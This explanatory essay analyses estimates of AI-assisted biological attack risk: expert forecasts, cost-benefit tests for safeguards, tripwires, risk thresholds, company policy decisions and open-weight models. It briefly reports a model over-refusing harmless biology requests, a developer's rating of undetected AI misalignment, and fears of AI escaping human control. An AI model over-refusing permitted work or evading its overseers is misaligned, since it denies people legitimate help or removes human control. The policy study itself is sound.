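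The change was small, but people had not expected the trial to settle the question, because their estimates also depended on who would try and what else could stop them. The trial measured neither. The 15 people who best predicted its results started with a lower estimate, 0.18%, and reduced it to 0.10%. This slightly favours the lower estimates, although people who are good at predicting a trial may not be good at predicting epidemics.

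The forecasters gave a median outbreak risk of 1.3% if half of the AI group in a future trial completed the core tasks. Righetti also specifies results that would trigger the model's higher estimate. One is a trial in which AI raises the share of science graduates who complete a full laboratory procedure within three months by ten percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. A trial would need roughly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, which is larger than the 2026 trial but feasible.

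Another year without such an epidemic should hardly change the estimate, because such a year is about 99% likely even if Righetti's figure for the case with AI help is right.

### How an earlier expert forecast turned out

Specialists have forecast attacks with weapons of mass destruction before. In late 2004 and early 2005, the American senator Richard Lugar sent a survey to 132 experts on arms control and national security, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported a median estimate of 10% for a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within five years, and 25% for a radiological attack, such as a "dirty bomb" that scatters radioactive material. The estimates for biological and chemical attacks were similar to the nuclear one or slightly higher.

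The survey became known instead for Lugar's statement that the answers suggested a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and 70% over ten. He inferred these figures from the answers to separate questions. If the biological and chemical estimates are also set at 10%, the combined risk could range from 25%, if the other attacks happened only when a radiological one did, to 55%, if no two happened in the same period. It would be 45% if the four were independent. Lugar warned that they were not independent and that the survey was not a scientific poll.

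Later writers often dropped such details. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects examples of how people have used the survey. A student thesis attributed the 50% to leading experts, and an economic analysis described the nuclear estimate as the chance of an attack on the United States, although Lugar had asked about the whole world.

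In the five years that followed, there was no attack with a nuclear weapon or a dirty bomb, and no biological attack with mass casualties. One respondent looked back on the group's "pessimistic findings" in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (December 2009). *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) is harsher, and lists the survey among prophecies of a terrorist attack with mass casualties within five or ten years.

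Whether the ten-year forecast failed depends on what counts as an attack. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in several truck bombs in 2007, although the explosions caused most of the deaths. In 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Lugar's summary referred to an attack on "a city or other target somewhere in the world" and did not restrict it to terrorists. On that reading, the forecast came true. Because people can't clearly score the forecast, it is of little use for judging the forecasters.

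Even if a predicted attack clearly fails to happen, that is only weak evidence against the forecast. Suppose one expert gives a 50% chance of an attack within five years and another gives 5%, and a reader considers them equally credible. Five years without an attack would have a 50% chance of happening if the first expert is right and a 95% chance if the second is. After five such years, the reader should raise the probability that the second expert is right from 50% to about 66%.

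Lugar also asked how many new countries would acquire nuclear weapons within ten years, and the answers are a clearer test. The median was four, and 69 of the 77 people who answered said two or more. Only North Korea, which first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, could count as a new nuclear power by 2015. Nearly nine in ten had therefore guessed too high, and bad luck is a less plausible explanation for that than for the failure of a 50% forecast.

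One possible reason is self-interest. The journalist Carl Bialik, whom Baxter and colleagues quote, argued in 2005 that experts tend to overstate risks because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in a later forecasting tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than experts did, which is consistent with Bialik's argument but doesn't prove it.

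Cutting every expert forecast by a fixed amount would still be wrong. Forecasters overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory, while the July 2025 panel underestimated how well AI models would do on tests. To adjust a group's forecast, an analyst needs to know how that group has performed on similar questions, and no group has a record of forecasting epidemics caused by lone actors.

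### How similar models give opposite answers

Righetti notes that experts have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism from similar models. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, published a mathematical model in 2006. With one set of plausible inputs, it gave a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. The political scientist John Mueller listed 20 barriers that a terrorist group would have to overcome. He calculated that a group with a 50% chance at each barrier would have about a one in a million chance of overcoming them all. If its chance at each were one in three, its overall chance would be less than one in three billion.

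Both scholars divided an attack into parts and multiplied their probabilities, so small differences in those probabilities can produce enormous differences in the result. With 20 barriers, a 94% chance of overcoming each gives an overall chance of 29%, while a 50% chance gives one in a million.

The estimate also depends on how many barriers the analyst lists. If an analyst splits one barrier into two and still gives the group a 50% chance at each, the estimate is halved even though the task is no harder. As with laboratory tasks, multiplying the chances also gives too low an estimate if the analyst doesn't account for the fact that a group that has overcome the first barriers is more likely than average to overcome the next.

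Part of the gap arises because Mueller's figures are for one attempt and Bunn's is for ten years, in which there could be several. But even 1,000 attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, would give only a 0.1% chance of an attack, so most of the disagreement is about how hard the task is.

The absence of a nuclear terrorist attack since 2006 does not show which side is right, because Bunn's example gave a 71% chance that none would happen in the first ten years. Both sides published their assumptions, so they would learn more by comparing their estimates for each barrier and looking for evidence where those estimates differ most.

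### False precision

Disagreements this large lead some critics to say that numbers make guesswork look more precise than it is. Forecasters cannot check a yearly probability of 0.15% against experience, and readers may remember the figure but forget how uncertain it was, as some did with the Lugar survey. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the survey of 272 experts mentioned at the start, cautions that its probabilities summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. It adds that slightly different definitions of the levels of harm could have moved some risks above or below 10%.

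The best reply is that describing a risk in words is usually less precise than giving a number, and no more honest. One assessment that Righetti cites defines a "remote" chance as anything from 0% to 5%. His estimates with and without AI help would both count as remote, although one is seven times the other. Numbers are also easier to challenge. Someone who thinks Righetti's attempt rate is too high can change it in the public version of his model and see how much the result falls.

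This reply supports publishing ranges and assumptions, but it doesn't justify reporting estimates more precisely than the ranges allow. Righetti's tables give 1.05% for a probability with a range of 0.15% to about 13%, and "about 1%" would be just as informative. The ranges are also guesses. Most of the July 2025 panel expected AI to pass the virology test after 2030, but AI passed it within months, which suggests that experts can be too confident even about questions they understand well. An analyst should ask whether a decision would still make sense if the true value were somewhat outside the stated range.

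### Attackers who adapt

Terrorists, unlike storms, may look for the weakest defence. The US National Academies raised this problem in 2008 in their review of the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment. Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox developed it in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), arguing that attackers can research their options before they choose and may know things that the defender's experts do not. The defender's probabilities can then be a poor guide to what attackers will do, even if the experts are unbiased and well trained.

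Suppose attackers are equally likely to choose either of two kinds of attack, one with a 20% chance of success and the other with a 10% chance. The average chance of success is 15%. A safeguard then cuts the chance for the first kind to 2%. If attackers kept choosing as before, the average would fall to 6%. If they all switched to the second kind, it would fall only to 10%. In that case, an analyst who assumed attackers' choices were fixed would estimate a reduction of nine percentage points instead of five.

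The problem is therefore most serious when an analyst compares safeguards. The analyst can calculate the risk twice, first assuming that attackers keep their present choices and then assuming that they all switch to the best remaining option. If a safeguard is worth its cost in both cases, the analyst doesn't have to predict how attackers will respond. Brown and Cox similarly recommended decisions that remain sound under many assumptions about what attackers know.

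Fixed probabilities are easier to defend in a rough estimate of the total risk from lone actors over a few years, because most lone actors have fewer options than a large organisation and are less able to study a country's defences. A model can also allow for some adaptation. In the scenario with AI help, for example, Righetti doubled the attempt rate for science graduates and for the general public. But he chose that increase by his own judgement, and evidence for how much people would adapt is still missing.

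### Thin evidence

Another objection is that the evidence that AI adds to biological risk at all is weak. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public research and found it new, often speculative, and limited in its methods and openness. It compared four tests of language models. One had no comparison group that used only the internet, two found no statistically significant uplift, and the fourth reported "minor uplift" without enough detail to judge it. The same contractor was involved in three of the four. The review concluded that the AI systems of the time posed no immediate risk. Four of the 13 authors worked for the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, which have an interest in the question, as do the companies that publish warnings.

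Peppin and colleagues also argued that access to information is only an early step towards an attack. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain, including skills, materials and facilities.

The GovAI model partly answers that request, since it includes the later steps and assigns a number to each. The two works' figures for one input are also roughly consistent. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Righetti's central estimate of the number of people capable without AI help is higher, at 89,000, but his range starts at 23,000 and so includes their figure.

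The estimate is also conditional on what future AI can do, so finding little uplift from earlier models does not contradict it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices made large gains on computer tasks, but the 2026 laboratory trial found no clear gain on the core physical tasks. This newer evidence weakens the objection for knowledge, but the objection is still strong for practical skill. It has hardly been answered for the attempt rate. Righetti considers the evidence on how many people would be willing to attack to be among the weakest in his model, and trials of AI models will not improve it.

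### Risks that combine

A model of one threat can also miss the harm that arises when several threats occur together, which Bales calls a polycrisis. In his argument, AI will contribute to several harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and wider access to weapons. These will interact and do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and the total could be large enough to cause a catastrophe. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study, and he gives no probability.

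Suppose that, on its own, an epidemic would kill a million people and a cyberattack on hospitals would kill 1,000. If the cyberattack happened during the epidemic and left patients without treatment, the epidemic might kill 1.2 million. Modelling the two events separately would leave out the almost 200,000 deaths caused by their interaction.

An analyst can represent some interactions between threats by changing an input. Disinformation that led people to ignore health advice would raise the average number of deaths, and a period of mass unemployment might raise the attempt rate. The analyst could rerun the epidemic model with these values and compare the results, but would still need estimates for the separate threats to tell how much the combination had added.

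The interactions can also reduce harm. AI that finds flaws in hospital software might keep hospitals running during an epidemic. Bales deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong. That is reasonable for showing that a danger is plausible, but an estimate of expected harm must also include the benefits.

No model can cover every combination of threats, because even ten threats form 45 pairs and more than 900 larger groups, and there is little data for any of them. It makes sense to start with pairs in which one event would disable the main defence against the other, such as a cyberattack on hospitals during an epidemic.

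## Using the estimate to decide on safeguards

Karnofsky's test for a safeguard, that it should prevent more expected damage than it costs, becomes a short formula:

e × ΔE > C + B

ΔE is the added harm expected each year without the safeguard, and e is the share of that harm the safeguard removes. C is the cost of building and running the safeguard, and B is the value of the benefits people lose because of it.

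Righetti's estimate of 12,000 additional expected deaths a year can be used as ΔE. At about $8.75 million per life, based on American government guidance, the added harm is about $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. These figures leave out illness and economic losses.

Suppose a safeguard removes half the added harm, costs $2 billion a year to run and deprives users of $6 billion in benefits. All three numbers are invented. The table applies them to Righetti's range and to the lower estimates from the model's reviewers.

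| Estimate | Added harm a year | Harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Righetti's range | $10 billion | $5 billion | –$3 billion |
| Six experts (2,000 deaths) | $18 billion | $9 billion | $1 billion |
| All 11 reviewers (6,000 deaths) | $53 billion | $26 billion | $18 billion |
| Righetti's central estimate (12,000 deaths) | $100 billion | $50 billion | $42 billion |
| High end of Righetti's range | $1 trillion | $500 billion | $492 billion |

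The safeguard pays for itself if the added harm is at least $16 billion a year, or about 1,800 deaths. At the low end of the range it loses $3 billion, but that is a poor reason to reject it, because the low end is only one possible value and the possible gains are much larger than the possible loss. If there were a 5% chance that the added harm was $10 billion a year, a 90% chance that it was $100 billion and a 5% chance that it was $1 trillion, the average would be about $140 billion a year.

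The uncertainty matters more for an expensive safeguard. Suppose a stricter version removes 90% of the added harm but costs $40 billion a year, including lost benefits. It removes another 40% of the added harm for $32 billion more than the cheaper version, so it is worth the extra cost only if the added harm is at least $80 billion a year. Righetti's central estimate meets that threshold, but the reviewers' median does not.

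The value placed on a life can also change the answer. Righetti mentions $3 million as a possible worldwide figure, which would reduce the central estimate to $36 billion. The cheaper safeguard would still pass and the upgrade would fail. But measuring losses in dollars gives less weight to people in poor countries, who may lose a larger share of their income in a pandemic.

Lost benefits are harder to measure than running costs. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because it had been refusing too many harmless ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes.

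In the example, a looser filter that wrongly blocked 85% fewer requests might reduce the lost benefits from $6 billion to $0.9 billion. If it also removed 45% of the added harm instead of 50%, the harm avoided would fall by $5 billion at Righetti's central estimate, almost cancelling the gain. At the reviewers' median, the harm avoided would fall by only $2.7 billion, so the looser filter would be better. A company therefore needs a risk estimate even to decide how many wrongly blocked requests to accept.

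Righetti favours targeted safeguards over broad restrictions, and compares this to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. Tens of thousands of expected deaths a year would be grave, but governments would still have to weigh them against other priorities, such as preventing natural pandemics.

### Tripwires, if-then commitments and limit evals

Strong safeguards can take years to develop, so a company that starts work on them only after finding a dangerous capability may be too late. A tripwire capability is one that calls for strong safeguards, agreed in advance, once a model has it. An if-then commitment is a company's promise that, if a model has a tripwire capability, the company will delay development or release unless those safeguards are in place.

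In one of Karnofsky's examples, the tripwire is a model's ability to guide a malicious person to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model had this ability could release it only in ways that reliably stopped determined people from getting such advice, and would have to store it securely enough that terrorists were highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

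People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can support the same commitment. Those who think the capability will arrive soon will expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive will expect the company to pay for little more than testing. The company can also use the commitment to decide which safeguards to work on and to estimate roughly when it will need them.

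A tripwire depends on a test that can detect the capability. Karnofsky proposed designing each tripwire together with a limit eval, the hardest practical test of whether a model has the capability. For the weapons adviser, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task of similar difficulty. A model that passed might still be unable to cause harm outside the test, but the developer would have no harder practical test to show this, and so should assume the danger is real.

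Developers can rely on easier tests, such as benchmarks, until a model starts to pass them. But a model may score poorly because the testers did not draw out its full abilities, or score well because it had memorised similar questions. Karnofsky therefore suggested a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when a model comes close to the tripwire.

Righetti specified a laboratory trial for science graduates that resembles a limit eval. It would have 100 participants and a budget of $100,000 for their work. The comparison group would have only AI of roughly 2023 standard. The GovAI model links one possible result of this trial to about $100 billion a year in expected harm, which is a reason to set the tripwire at that result. But such trials are slow, so without a buffer the result could come after the release it was meant to inform.

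### Limits on capability and limits on risk

A tripwire sets how capable a model may be before stronger safeguards apply, not how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares tripwires with two other kinds of limit.

| Threshold | What it measures | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing power used in training | The European Union's AI Act sets stricter requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Computing power is a poor guide to risk |
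| Capability | What the model can do | The model can guide a non-expert in producing a known weapon | The same capability can carry different risks in different conditions |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | The chance that criminals use the model to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated amount | Estimates of risk are unreliable |

Other industries use risk thresholds. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk from a plant unacceptable if a member of the public's chance of being killed by it is above one in 10,000 per year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below one in a million.

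These limits would not transfer easily to AI. Righetti's 12,000 additional deaths a year, spread over 8 billion people, are a yearly risk of about 1.5 in a million for the average person. That is only slightly above the "broadly acceptable" level in the British nuclear standard. But the deaths would come in rare epidemics that might each kill millions, so a useful limit for AI would have to cover the size of the event as well as the risk to each person.

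Companies mostly use capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities much more reliably than they can estimate the resulting harm. Righetti's estimates of the yearly probability of an epidemic when people have AI help range from 0.15% to about 13%. If the limit were 1%, a company could justify either adding safeguards or leaving them out by choosing a figure from that range. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. Risk thresholds also force whoever sets them to decide openly how much harm is acceptable in return for the benefits.

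Capability thresholds depend on that judgement implicitly. A capability threshold that was reasonable when few people wanted to attack could be too lax if attempts became more common, or too strict if controls on materials improved. A risk threshold would account for both changes. It would also let a company use a cheaper safeguard that reduced the risk by the same amount.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to work out which capabilities would push the risk above that limit, and rely mainly on tests of those capabilities when making decisions. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures are adequate.

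In the GovAI model's scenario with AI help, another 10% of science graduates gain the laboratory skill, and the yearly probability of an epidemic rises by about 0.9 percentage points. If regulators would accept an increase of only 0.1 points, and risk rose in proportion to the number of capable graduates, the tripwire would be about another 1% of graduates gaining the skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, a trial would need more than 2,000 people in each group. A strict limit on risk can therefore set the tripwire at an increase too small for any affordable trial to detect, and companies would then have to rely on easier tests with a wide buffer.

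Severity alone is not enough for a risk threshold either. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Righetti concludes that the added risk in the GovAI scenarios would meet this definition. But the definition does not include a probability, so an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would meet it whether the yearly chance was 1% or one in a million.

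### What companies decided in 2025 and 2026

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. In July of that year, OpenAI designated a model "High" for biology as a precaution. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "Critical" cyber capabilities, and it designated the model "Critical" the next month.

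Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and with novel ones (CB-2). In June 2026 it concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, which was also a judgement about capability. None of these decisions appears to have come with a published numerical probability of catastrophe.

A company can have good reason to add a safeguard against a capability that it cannot rule out. In the example with the cheaper safeguard, suppose the model has probability c of having the capability, which would add $100 billion a year in harm. The safeguard costs $8 billion and avoids c × $50 billion of expected harm, so it is worthwhile if c is above 16%. Greenblatt guessed there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3 could substantially help with such weapons if testers drew out its full capabilities. At 35%, the safeguard would avoid $17.5 billion of expected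 harm, about twice its cost.

"Could not rule out" can mean a 1% chance or a 35% chance, and in this example only the higher figure justifies the cost. Publishing even a rough probability would let outsiders check whether a company's safeguards are proportionate. It could also expose the company to criticism or legal claims if something went wrong, which may be one reason companies prefer to describe capabilities instead.

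Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to a risk assessment because it also judges the likelihood of harm, although it states its headline conclusions in words rather than numbers. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as low, and it calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected "very unlikely". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

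The August report also updated Anthropic's thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. A company may have good reasons to move a threshold as it learns more. But if the threshold only describes a capability, outsiders can't easily tell how much more or less risk the new version allows. If the company also stated a limit on risk, they could compare the new threshold with that limit.

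Anthropic has also changed what it promises to do when safeguards are not ready. In 2024, Karnofsky described a policy that committed the company to pause development and deployment if necessary. The February 2026 version dropped that pledge. Nathan Calvin, whose objections Mowshowitz discusses, says the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticism by listing costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including filtering biology requests very strictly and delaying its Mythos model.

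The case for dropping the pledge depends on what competitors do. If a pause by one company would lead users to switch to an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, it could hurt the company badly and prevent little harm. But every company can make this argument about its rivals. The original if-then commitments were also meant as a trial of rules that regulators could later impose on every developer, which would mean that no company had to pause alone.

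Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 19 October the company removed a goal it had completed ahead of schedule. The goal was to build an internal method that could find weaknesses in its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. The company compared an automated system with the programmes it ran between April and September. The comparison is useful evidence of how thoroughly Anthropic tests its safeguards, but it doesn't give a value for e. To estimate e, the company would need to know what share of dangerous attempts the safeguards stop, including attempts by people who never joined a reward programme.

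### When a comparable model is public

All these calculations assume that people can use the model only through its developer. A developer that hosts the model on its own computers can screen requests and close accounts. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, 2026).

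Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Users can remove the built-in safeguards, and the developer can't monitor what they do with their copies. The developer also can't recall the model, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. If a release added $100 billion a year in expected harm and society took five years to develop adequate defences, the total expected harm would be $500 billion, and the developer couldn't reduce it by withdrawing the model after a bad first year.

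Open models also limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve. If a quarter of potential attackers could and would switch to an open model of similar ability, a safeguard that would otherwise remove half of the added harm would remove only about 38%. If all of them switched, it would remove almost none.

The value of safeguards on a hosted model therefore depends on how soon a comparable open model appears. Özcan and colleagues report that in 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated this lag at about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and expected it to shrink rapidly. A safeguard that avoids $50 billion of harm a year would avoid about $21 billion in five months and $92 billion in 22 months, both well above the cost of the cheaper safeguard over the same period. The stricter safeguard costs an extra $32 billion a year and avoids another $40 billion of harm, so it can also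 be worthwhile while the lag lasts, but companies have less time to recover its development costs.

Greenblatt estimated that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than keeping such models behind good safeguards. At $1 million to $10 million per life, that is a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open release would be as large.

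Greenblatt's central figure is about eight times Righetti's, though within the wide range of the GovAI model. Part of the difference may be that Righetti counted only lone actors. Greenblatt's explanation was also brief. He put the increase in the annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he said killed about 30 million people, at somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000 from pandemics of that size alone, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points.

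One reader objected to the estimate because terrorists who want to do as much damage as possible already have cheap ways to do it and don't use them. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of potential attackers reduces the risk substantially, but argued that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify the low probabilities in his estimate, especially if an early attack inspired others. Another reader thought 0.1% was too low. A third compared the estimate with the average death toll from epidemics since 1900, which is about 2.4 million a year when scaled to today's population. Greenblatt's figure would raise that average by about 4%, far too little to detect in a record dominated by a few large pandemics.

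Despite his estimate, Greenblatt thought that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. He feared that later AI systems could escape human control and kill far more people, and he expected open models to reduce that danger by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He called the benefit uncertain and did not campaign for such releases. One reader replied that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could keep most of the research benefit by releasing only small models until those also became dangerous. This would reduce ΔE in the formula without adding much to B.

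The disagreement has become more practical since then. *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes a recent letter in favour of open models from Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies. Supporters argue that malicious people will get such models anyway and that others can use them for defence. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities. That position doesn't settle what to do about models that have such capabilities, and the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

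Greenblatt recommended that developers of open models leave virology out of the training data of any model that might help amateurs, and that they support tighter checks by the suppliers of biological materials. Unlike protections built into a model, supplier checks still work when an attacker switches to another model. The shorter the lag between hosted and open models, the more of a safety budget should go to protections of this kind.
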